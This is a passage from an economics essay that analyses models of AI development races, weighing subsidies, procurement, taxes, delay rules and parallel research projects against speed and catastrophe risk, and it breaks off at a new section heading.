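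These results also depend on what the teams want. If both maximise profit, both compete from the start, and a 25% subsidy for team 2, the weaker team, raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 21.6% to about 22.2%. Helping the weaker team therefore no longer does harm. The same rate of subsidy for team 1, the leader, raises the chance to about 23.7%. It costs 3.3% of the prize, compared with 2.2% for team 2's subsidy, but still raises the chance of success more relative to its cost.

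The formula is biased against a second team because it pools both teams' efforts and gives no value to trying a different approach. If a is 0.4 for both, two teams with an effort of 30 each do as well as one team with 60. However much the two original teams spent, the chance that at least one succeeds could never exceed 40%. By contrast, two projects that succeed or fail independently, with chances of 40% and 30%, would produce at least one success 58% of the time. The model assumes this benefit away, so it does not refute the argument for having several developers because they might try different things.

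### Does it matter whether the government pays for costs or results?

The same extension can be used to compare a subsidy with a purchase. Suppose that, instead of paying 25% of team 1's costs, the government promises to pay for a finished system, with a payment equal to a third of the prize and in addition to it. Success is now worth 1.33 to team 1, and its coefficient becomes 0.4 × 1.33/0.005 − 20, or 86.7, the same as with the subsidy. The chance of success is again 32.5%, so the government's expected payment is also the same, at 10.8% of the prize.

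The two schemes produce the same effort at the same cost to the government for two reasons. Effort depends on the value of the prize divided by the cost of effort, so a government can raise it equally well by increasing the prize or by subsidising the work, and a team that always breaks even puts all of the support into effort. If team 1 were the only entrant and maximised profit, effort would still be the same under both schemes, but the purchase would cost the government about 7.6% of the prize and the subsidy about 3.3%, because a profit-seeking team keeps some of a reward for success.

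So the model gives no reason to prefer procurement to subsidies, and if anything slightly favours subsidies. But it leaves out most of the practical differences between them by assuming that teams can always finance themselves and don't mind risk, that the government knows what effort costs, and that nobody acquires any rights over the finished system. A government that prefers procurement must be relying on one of these omitted differences, most plausibly the rights.

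### Should a government exclude the leader?

A government could also change the field by excluding a competitor. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, found that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude those who value the political prize most. If one lobbyist values the prize far more than the others do, the others make little effort and that lobbyist can win without spending much, so excluding the strongest lobbyist makes the rest compete harder.

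Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give the formula for expected total effort, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest values among the bidders:

expected total effort = (v₁ + v₂) × v₂ ÷ 2v₁

If three developers value a prize at 200, 60 and 50 and all three are admitted, only the first two bid, and their bids total 39 on average. If the government excludes the first, the other two compete and the average total rises to about 46, so a politician who keeps the bids would gain by excluding the developer who values the prize most.

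A government that wants a frontier system has less reason to exclude the leader, since it doesn't keep the bids. If it cares only about the best result, it should look at the highest effort, not the total. In this example, excluding the leader raises total effort but lowers the expected highest effort from 33 to about 32. If the values were closer together, exclusion could instead raise the highest effort, but a higher total alone is not a good reason to exclude the most capable developer.

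Gale and Stegeman also show that the case for exclusion depends on the highest bidder always winning. They propose a handicap under which the leader wins only if it beats everyone else by a margin announced in advance. The leader would rather add the margin to its bid than lose, as long as the margin is smaller than its advantage over the runner-up. With values of 200 and 60, a margin of almost 140 raises the expected total from 39 to nearly 179. Under the best rule of this kind, the organizer never gains by excluding the strongest bidder, though it may gain by excluding some bidders in the middle.

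A government that runs a research tournament could handicap the strongest entrant by holding it to a stricter standard. The government would need to know how much the top two developers value the prize, and it might struggle to justify treating them unequally. But a handicap keeps the leader in the contest and under pressure, whereas a large subsidy for the follower can drive the leader out.

### Second prizes and taxes

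Naudé and Dimitri fear that the winning system will be unfriendly, perhaps because the winner neglected safety. They consider a ban on AGI research infeasible, so they propose other ways to steer the race.

One is a second prize for an advanced system that falls short of dominance. A team's chance of winning the main prize is at most a, and its chance of winning only the second prize, worth α, is at most d. The second prize affects how much a team spends in the same way as raising a to a + αd. Suppose α is 0.2 and d is 0.5 for both teams. Team 1 then spends as if its a were 0.5 instead of 0.4. Its coefficient rises from 60 to 80, and it still enters alone. Its chance of building the dominant system rises from 30% to 32% (0.4 × 80/100). It has a 40% chance of getting only the second prize and a 28% chance of getting nothing.

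Equation 16 of the 2018 paper sets the probability for the dominant system equal to a + αd − cb, which is 40% in this example. But that quantity is the team's expected winnings, which include the value of the second prize (32% plus 0.2 times 40%). Under the model's definitions, the probability is 32%. The mistake exaggerates the effect but doesn't change its direction.

Naudé and Dimitri ask how a government could make an unfriendly discovery less likely, but the main difficulty with their first suggestion is that it makes the dominant discovery more likely. They acknowledge this effect and say that it makes public control more urgent. They also expect the extra investment to improve the quality of the research, and hence the safety of the result, but their model has no variable for quality or safety, so extra effort only raises the chance of a discovery.

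A second prize might even start a race. If team 1's highest chance of success were 0.09, its coefficient would be −2 and it would stay out. The same second prize would raise the coefficient to 18, and the team would enter. Unless it creates a tie, a second prize doesn't add competitors to a race that already has one. Naudé and Dimitri say in their conclusion that it does, but under their Corollary 2, still only the strongest team enters.

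These conclusions assume that the same research leads to both prizes. If a team could win the second prize with different, safer work, the prize might draw effort away from the dominant system. That would be a much better argument for a second prize, but testing it would require a different model.

Their proposed tax does push in the intended direction. The government scores the winning system's friendliness, f, from 0 to 1, and taxes the winner at t = 1 − f. The coefficient becomes (1 − t)a/c − b. If both teams expect a rate of 50%, team 1 cuts its effort from 60 to 20, and its chance of success falls from 30% to 20%. If they expect 75%, team 1 gives up. A tax that stops all research has the effect of a ban unless the government builds the system itself, though Naudé and Dimitri compare a very high tax to nationalisation.

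When the teams differ in how careful they are, a tax can determine which one races. Suppose team 1 would build an unfriendly system, taxed at 50%, and team 2 a perfectly friendly one, which is untaxed. Team 1's coefficient falls to 20 while team 2's stays at 40, so team 2 races alone and succeeds 20% of the time. In this example, any tax above 25% on team 1 alone is enough to keep it out of the race. The overall chance of success is the same as under a 50% tax on both teams, but any system built will be friendly.

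This works only if officials can measure friendliness, developers can predict their score before they invest, and the government can collect the tax. Collecting it would be hard if the winner really did come to dominate the world. The prospect of a tax bill after a catastrophe also would not deter developers who did not foresee the catastrophe.

Naudé and Dimitri favour combining the tax with public procurement, which they would also use to introduce a second prize. The tax and the second prize have opposite effects. In the example, a 25% tax on the main prize exactly cancels the effect of the second prize and returns team 1's coefficient to 60. A government could still use the two together to reward friendly systems and penalise others, but it couldn't expect the combination to slow the race in general.

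### Where does procurement come in?

The model does not include procurement. The closest equivalent to procurement is the second prize, which increases both effort and the chance of the outcome that Naudé and Dimitri fear.

Their other arguments for procurement come from outside the model. A public buyer could require constraints on the system, such as limited autonomy or no goals of its own, and insist that developers try it first in a virtual world. It could also coordinate the search and avoid "excess competition". The coordination argument fits badly with the model, whose main result is that one team races alone, and with the EU's pre-commercial procurement, which they cite in support but which pays several suppliers to compete.

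In a column for a general audience, *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, Naudé and Dimitri say that procurement by the EU and US agencies should promote coordination and transparency, help fund the high sunk costs of research on a friendly AI, and spread knowledge and tools. Of these aims, only the funding has a counterpart in the model. If the funding lowers the unit cost of effort, it is a subsidy, and it makes the leading team spend more. Transparency may also have drawbacks, since their 2018 paper quotes a finding that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another.

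The case for public leadership therefore rests mostly on the doubtful claim that AGI is a public good. The model can support a tax on dangerous systems if a government can measure the danger. It doesn't show that a government should commission AGI, let alone from a single supplier.

### A model with a buyer but no race

Naudé and Dimitri do model a purchase in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They limit the paper to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and describe it as a complement to their work on races. Their 2024 book with the economist Thomas Gries also treats races and procurement in separate chapters. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* again stresses the teams' goals and the second prize, and *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion* covers procurement as a reward for ethical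 development (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri 2024).

In the 2021 model, a single company invests an amount C and succeeds with probability π(C). If it succeeds, it earns revenue R from the market. The paper's example uses π(C) = a(1 − e^(−bC)), so each extra unit of investment raises the chance of success by less than the one before, and the chance never reaches a. The company invests only if a × b × R is greater than 1. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and R = 16, the product is 0.8, so the company doesn't invest.

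A public buyer now offers a contract. It pays p if the project succeeds and a smaller sum q if it fails, and the company keeps the intellectual property and the market revenue. The company's best total investment becomes

ln(ab(R + p − q)) ÷ b

Once the company has the contract, only the difference between the payments p and q affects how much it invests. If the difference is 24, it invests about 6.9 and succeeds 25% of the time. Raising both payments by the same amount makes the contract more attractive but doesn't change the investment.

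The model's treatment of ethics is weaker. The company chooses an ethical level e, which costs ce, and a higher level improves its chance of getting the contract. Naudé and Dimitri say that the company balances this benefit against the added cost. But in their equations the chance of technical success depends on C + ce, so a dollar spent on ethics advances the project as much as a dollar spent on anything else. For any given budget, the company therefore does best by spending all of it on ethics. If safety work were always this productive, developers would hardly need an incentive to do it. Races are a concern because a developer that spends money or time on safety may fall behind a rival that spends the same amount on getting ahead.

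## What does another developer do to speed and safety?

Contest models predict who wins a race but not when. A government worried about a race also needs to know how much sooner a breakthrough comes when another developer joins, and whether the developers then take more risks. Economists worked out the timing around 1980 in models of firms racing for a patent, and recent work on AI has added the risks developers take.

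### Why races can go too fast

In an R&D race, each developer has a hazard rate for the breakthrough, and the first to succeed takes the prize. If their chances are independent, the hazard rates add up. If each has a rate of 0.2 a year, two developers have a combined rate of 0.4, which cuts the expected wait from 60 months to 30. A third developer cuts it to 20 months, and a fourth to 15. Each additional developer shortens the wait by less than the one before.

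Glenn Loury (1979) used a race of this kind to ask whether competing firms do too much research. Suppose the prize is 100, each project costs 20 at the start, and developers discount future money at 5% a year. With n developers, the prize is worth on average

100 × 0.2n ÷ (0.2n + 0.05)

in today's money. That comes to 80 with one developer, 88.9 with two and 94.1 with four. The second project adds 8.9 and costs 20, so a planner who cared only about the prize would pay for one project. But four developers would enter, because each can expect a quarter of 94.1, or 23.5, which is more than it pays. A fifth would bring everyone's share down to 19, so it stays out. Most of what the later entrants expect to win comes at the expense of the earlier ones.

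This assumes that society gains no more from the breakthrough than the winner does. If the breakthrough is worth more than about 1,100 to society, or 11 times the prize, the fourth project is worth its cost, and above about 1,800, four projects are too few. A very useful technology could be worth either amount, so the classic models don't prove that a race for AI is wasteful.

In Loury's model, firms commit their money at the start, and each invests less as rivals join, although the breakthrough still comes sooner. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) let firms pay as they go until somebody wins, and found that each firm then spends more when it has more rivals. Suppose that spending x a year gives a developer a hazard rate h of 0.1 × √x. With the same prize and discount rate, its expected profit is

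(100h − x) ÷ (h + rival's h + 0.05)

A developer with no rival does best by spending 3.2 a year, and it succeeds after 5.6 years on average. Two racing developers spend 12.1 a year each, and the first success comes after 1.4 years on average. If the two maximised their joint profit instead, they would each spend 1.8 a year and the average wait would be 3.7 years. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) likewise found that competition can push research beyond the speed that is best for society. Frontier developers build data centres in advance but pay for staff and electricity as they go, so it is unclear from these models whether a new rival makes each existing developer spend more.

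As in Naudé and Dimitri's main case, public money has much the same effect whether it rewards results or covers costs. In the example with upfront costs, a government could promise to buy the winner's system for an extra 50, or it could pay a third of every developer's costs. Either way, seven developers enter instead of four, the expected wait falls from 15 months to under nine, and the government spends a little under 50. If the government instead finances one project in full, only three others find it worthwhile to enter, so the public project replaces a private one and the breakthrough comes no sooner.

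### Adding a shared danger

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Suppose each developer also has a hazard rate of 0.02 a year for a catastrophe that harms everyone. With one developer, the chance that the catastrophe comes before the breakthrough is 0.02/0.22, or 9.1%. With two, it is 0.04/0.44, also 9.1%. If the race ends at the first breakthrough, an identical newcomer makes both outcomes come sooner but doesn't change the odds of which comes first. The newcomer adds danger only if it makes developers less careful, or if the losers continue dangerous work after somebody has won.

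Earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. Fear of a shared catastrophe may not restore them. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy, because the loss falls on all of them whoever causes it and so lowers the payoffs from deploying now and from letting a rival deploy by the same amount. This argument is convincing if the rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, but less convincing if a developer's own haste adds to the danger, because waiting then makes the developer itself safer.

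### Who should get cheap computing power?

Computing power can go into making a system more capable or into making it safer, so a government that subsidises it can't be sure which it will get. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice with two equations:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

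A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of research improves with more compute. θ is the trade-off between safety and performance. A more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive and easier if it is negative. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of no disaster. A disaster cancels the prize and imposes a loss on every developer.

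Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples the compute it uses for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0, its safety also doubles, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 89%. If θ is 1, the chance stays at 80%, and if θ is 2, it falls to 67%. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute for everybody increases safety if θ is below α/β and reduces it if θ is above. A subsidy to all developers can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier systems.

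A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. Smaller subsidies may make a disaster more likely unless θ is low. The result for large subsidies assumes that performance is useful only for winning. A developer that wants a more capable system for its own sake, or expects to earn more from one, would keep putting compute into performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

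Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens when one of two developers is twice as productive as the other and the government halves the price of compute for one of them. The answer depends partly on whether either developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can. Two developers that are each 90% safe are only 81% safe together in the first case, but 90% safe in the second.

- Where both can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is better to help the weaker developer. Helping the leader widens the gap and makes the follower cut corners.
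- With a moderately high θ, it is best to help the leader, which can then afford to be more careful. Help for the follower would bring the two closer together and make them race harder.
- With a very high θ, helping the leader is still better than helping the follower or both, but no subsidy at all is best.
- If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping the follower whenever θ is above −1.

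Many people would rather help the more cautious developer, and in the model this makes disaster less likely if caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the other developer thinks it is very easy, and only the winner's system is dangerous. When the two disagree less, helping the cautious one often makes disaster more likely. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, helping the less cautious developer is better under many assumptions. A reckless developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for this with its own safety spending. When the reckless developer is ahead, it is under less pressure, and its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

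These findings are less certain than a formal model can make them seem. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model in general, so they calculated equilibria for many sets of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, although a subsidy that drives out a rival or attracts a new one could change the result. Jensen and colleagues themselves warn against judging moderate subsidies by what very large ones would do.

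In this model, a purchase that pays for one supplier's compute is a subsidy to one developer. In practice, though, a contract could specify how much of the compute must go into safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a discount for developers that promise a certain level of safety. A safety requirement like this would govern how the supplier uses the money, but its rivals might still cut corners to keep up.

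### More firms or more resources?

A subsidy can keep more developers in a race and give each of them more to spend. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that these two changes can have opposite effects. Each firm in their model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share of its portion into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

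Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that being first is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, that whoever builds AGI has a 15% chance of causing one, and that a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. A firm that builds AGI can expect 0.85 × 10 − 15, or −6.5, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −15, while one that joins and has an even chance of winning can expect −10.75. Dziuda gives this explanation in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. It would also account for AI executives who warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology.

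In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make a catastrophe less likely if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because firms then have room to work on safety as well as capability, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Subsidising every firm is a good idea only when there are few of them, and subsidising one firm is a bad idea if it merely keeps an extra competitor going.

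It is hard to say whether frontier AI is above or below the critical number, which presumably depends on the value of being first and the harm a catastrophe would do. People disagree widely about both. The fixed pool also describes some inputs better than others. A new developer may have to take its chips and researchers from existing developers, but it often brings its own investors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that adding a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by leading private competitors to be more careful. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a government commissioning its own system. It depends on the project being slower and safer than its rivals, which a government that wants to win the race may not accept. Ordering a system from a company that is already racing doesn't add a cautious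 developer unless the contract changes how that company works.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between N equal developers and derives how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out what all of them hope to earn.

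Suppose the total hazard of catastrophe falls by V if every developer waits one more month. V isn't always positive, because delay gives researchers time to learn about safety but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. If only one developer waits, the hazard falls by V/N, because each of the N projects carries an equal share of the danger.

Waiting has two costs for that developer. It gets its reward a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, Π. When all are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces this by about κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. To express the loss as a share of everything the developer expects, Gan divides it by Π/N + B, where B is what a developer earns whoever comes first. The result is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB)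 is the prize's share of what all the developers stand to gain. So the developer accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying by N, if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a rule delayed everyone by a month, the developers would together gain all of V and none would fall behind, so they would jointly accept the rule if V ≥ r. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With these values, a month's delay is worthwhile under a common rule if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25%, but a racing developer will wait only if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

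| | Share of compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would put half their compute into research, and chose κ to produce that share. The row for three racing developers is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing developer accepts a month's delay for a reduction of 1.7%, and a common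 rule lowers the danger by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three developers choose a 50% share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

The effect of adding developers also depends on whether each project becomes less dangerous as the field grows. In the table it does, because each project carries 1/N of the total danger. Gan also considers projects whose hazard stays the same as others join. The reduction that a racing developer demands is then about 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. So from the fourth developer on, each can put a smaller share of its compute into research as others join. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there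 are more dangerous projects.

### Paying the winner or paying everyone

Gan doesn't model public funding, but the formula suggests that it matters a lot whether a payment depends on coming first. Suppose three developers are racing, and a government promises whichever finishes first a purchase large enough to double the prize. This would raise π from 1/2 to 2/3 and the required reduction from 8.3% to about 10.8%, slightly more than with four developers and no purchase. All three would then put as much compute into research as they could. If the government instead doubled what each developer earns regardless of finishing order, π would fall to 1/3 and the required reduction to about 5.8%, not far above the 5% for a two-developer race.

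Buying from every developer that finishes safely could therefore calm the race, while a single order for the first to finish would intensify it. A large omission from the calculation is that developers might spend the money on more compute. A compute grant would speed up the research, even if it also made coming first less important.

A government could also pay one of three developers to slow to the pace of the common rule. The other two would then reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from a rule for all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, but Gan's model doesn't guarantee this. With Gan's numbers, a slight slowdown by one of three developers has no effect on the others. If there were four developers and the same prize,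 the others would speed up a little. A contract with one careful supplier may therefore improve safety less than it appears to.

### Would publishing everything slow the race?

In Gan's model, developers slow down without any rule about pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the prize no longer rewards speed. Each developer's research also makes everyone's systems more advanced, which adds to the danger from all the projects. A developer that holds back delays the shared frontier by its 1/N share of the effect and reduces the total hazard in the same proportion. It therefore accepts delay whenever V ≥ r, as it would under a common rule.

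Real publication is far from this. Gan notes that a developer that publishes late keeps a head start, that private research brings back the reasons to race, and that foreign rivals can use what domestic developers publish. The best open-weight models already trail the closed ones by months, and published weights don't fully reveal how a developer made them. Gan also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the model doesn't count the harm that people might do with published capabilities.

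The result supports a government requiring publication from everyone it funds. A clause in a single purchase contract would do much less. The supplier's rivals would see its findings while keeping their own private, and a good supplier might refuse to sign.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It calls for four layers of control at each company: internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the checks work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)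 reports that the text is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. It could still make the race less dangerous by getting companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the three-developer race would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the developers would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would fall to 4.1%.

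Gan may slightly underrate the audits. Safety effort and speed are separate choices in the model, but an auditor who finds a serious fault could persuade a board to postpone a release, though nothing in the accord obliges the board to do so. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions that later laws might codify the four layers. That would make the audits compulsory but, as Gan points out, would still let the companies set the pace.

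A common rule on pace would need an exception from competition law, or at least careful treatment under it, and a developer that secretly broke the rule would gain a lead. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain.

### Can rivals compete on safety?

Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, called it a blessing in March 2026 that the US had at least five frontier AI labs, which overtake one another in some test every week. With five developers, the largest number for which Gan gives a figure, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is 81%. The two views differ mostly because Baasch was talking about market concentration, while Gan's model leaves out the benefits to customers.

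Customers may also want safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that Anthropic set out to show that a careful company could succeed, and so get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. For example, a company that sells an AI agent has a strong reason to stop it from deleting customers' files.

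In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this is the case where θ is low or negative. Their example is driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. If frontier AI were like this, cheaper compute for all developers would make disaster less likely, and a government that wanted to help only one developer might do well to choose the weaker one.

But customers reward only the safety they can notice. The insurance paper argues that frontier developers neglect research on possible catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Product reviews don't reflect the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and most of its victims wouldn't be customers of the company that caused it. Amodei now thinks that developers must improve their models more slowly as well as invest in prevention. One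 could suspect his motives, since his company might gain from rules on its rivals. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that even a purely self-interested firm could want such rules because they let it be careful without falling behind.

Competition can also make developers wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe system now or test it first and deploy later. Early deployment wins customers, but it also reveals whether the system is safe, and a rival can learn from that without taking the risk. When the system is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, the firms may rush to deploy. At higher risk, fewer firms deploy early than would maximize their joint profits, because each hopes to learn from the other. At still higher risk, neither deploys early, whether they compete or cooperate.

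Firms are more likely to rush when their systems are similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that holds back risks losing customers to a rival whose system works. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the advantage of moving first and limiting how similar the technologies become. A government that subsidises several developers can help limit this similarity by choosing teams with different methods. Equal grants to companies that all build much the same model would leave the pressure to rush in place.

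## When are several attempts better than one?

A more direct benefit of funding teams with different methods is that, when nobody knows which method will work, at least one is more likely to succeed. The economist Richard Nelson developed this argument at RAND, a research institute that was studying how the US Air Force developed new weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, couldn't tell which alternative was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

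*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through a fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, and picks a good one if it has one.

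| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only bad designs from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. The third costs slightly more than it saves but delivers the aircraft four months sooner, and Nelson valued each month at $1 million. He concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

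Scherer objects that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. It beats building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Combining the two approaches can work better than either alone. For projects with a 1% chance of success each, Scherer found that splitting the attempts into two rounds, and running the second only if the first failed, was substantially more profitable than running them all at once. Third and fourth rounds added little further profit.

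### What is another attempt worth?

If n attempts succeed or fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the public, however many teams achieve it, and each attempt costs 100 and has a 50% chance of success. One attempt has an expected value of 500, or 400 after its cost. A second raises the chance of at least one success to 75%, which adds 250 before costs, and a third raises it to 87.5%, which adds 125. A fourth would add only 62.5, less than it costs, so three attempts are best. If success were worth 10,000, the best number would be six.

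The benefit of making several attempts depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared problem defeats every attempt, perhaps because all the teams use a training method that cannot reach the target. If each attempt still has a 50% chance of success overall, it must succeed 71.4% of the time when the shared problem is absent, since 0.7 × 71.4% is 50%. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.286ⁿ), which can never exceed 70%.

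| Attempts | Net value if failures are independent | Net value with a 30% common cause | Net value if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 550 | 442.9 | 300 |
| 3 | 575 | 383.7 | 200 |
| 4 | 537.5 | 295.3 | 100 |

Two attempts are best with the common cause of failure, and one is best if failures coincide completely. The second attempt breaks even when the correlation between the two teams' failures is 0.6, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the teams always fail together.

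After funding one team, a government can gain more by adding a less promising team with a different method than by adding another team with the same method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a common cause makes every team using the usual method fail. A second team using that method then adds 142.9 to the expected value. A team with an unusual method that doesn't depend on the same assumptions adds 150, even if its chance of success is only 30% (the first team's 0.5 chance of failure × 0.3 × the 1,000 that success is worth).

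The table counts only the benefits of success. If each attempt also carried a danger with an expected cost of 50, the third attempt would add 125 in benefits but cost 150, including the danger. The government should then stop at two attempts, even if failures are independent.

### How alike are frontier developers?

Independent researchers have long tended to make the same discoveries at about the same time. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain that this happens because much of the knowledge researchers build on is public. They also show that a winner-take-all market produces too many duplicate discoveries, because each team cares about its own chance of winning and not about whether it adds anything to the others' work.

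Frontier models from different developers can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests this may be because the developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar methods of learning from human feedback, and build on the transformer architecture. If the failures of whole projects were as strongly correlated, a second attempt in the example would add only 45 to 65, less than its cost of 100.

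That reading of the figures is doubtful because the paper measures a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who picked their probabilities at random would both be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no. If half the answers were yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The correlation would be lower for independent forecasters who were more accurate, so the models probably do share some real weaknesses, but it's hard to say how many. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that claims about how alike models are depend on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

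Similar wrong answers from models also don't necessarily mean that their developers are likely to fail together. A government needs to know whether the developers would miss the same target, and the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured are perhaps more relevant to that. Several developers reach the same scores within months of one another. This suggests either that an obstacle for one developer is often a minor one for the next, or that they all meet the same obstacles and overcome them with the same methods. If they rely on the same methods, extra developers protect against delay or mismanagement at one company but not against the limits of those methods.

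Attempts that use different methods can still fail together if they share suppliers or staff. Two developers that wait for chips from the same factory will both be late if it closes, and researchers who move between companies bring along their ideas about what works. A government that pays for several attempts should therefore ask applicants about their chips, data and key staff as well as their designs, because four teams that share these may provide little more variety than one.

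Competition may lead developers to try more varied approaches. *The road not taken*, an economic model of firms' research choices, finds that more intense competition between firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. It is uncertain whether this holds for frontier AI, because a developer that copies a proven method runs less risk of falling behind.

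### One large project or two small ones?

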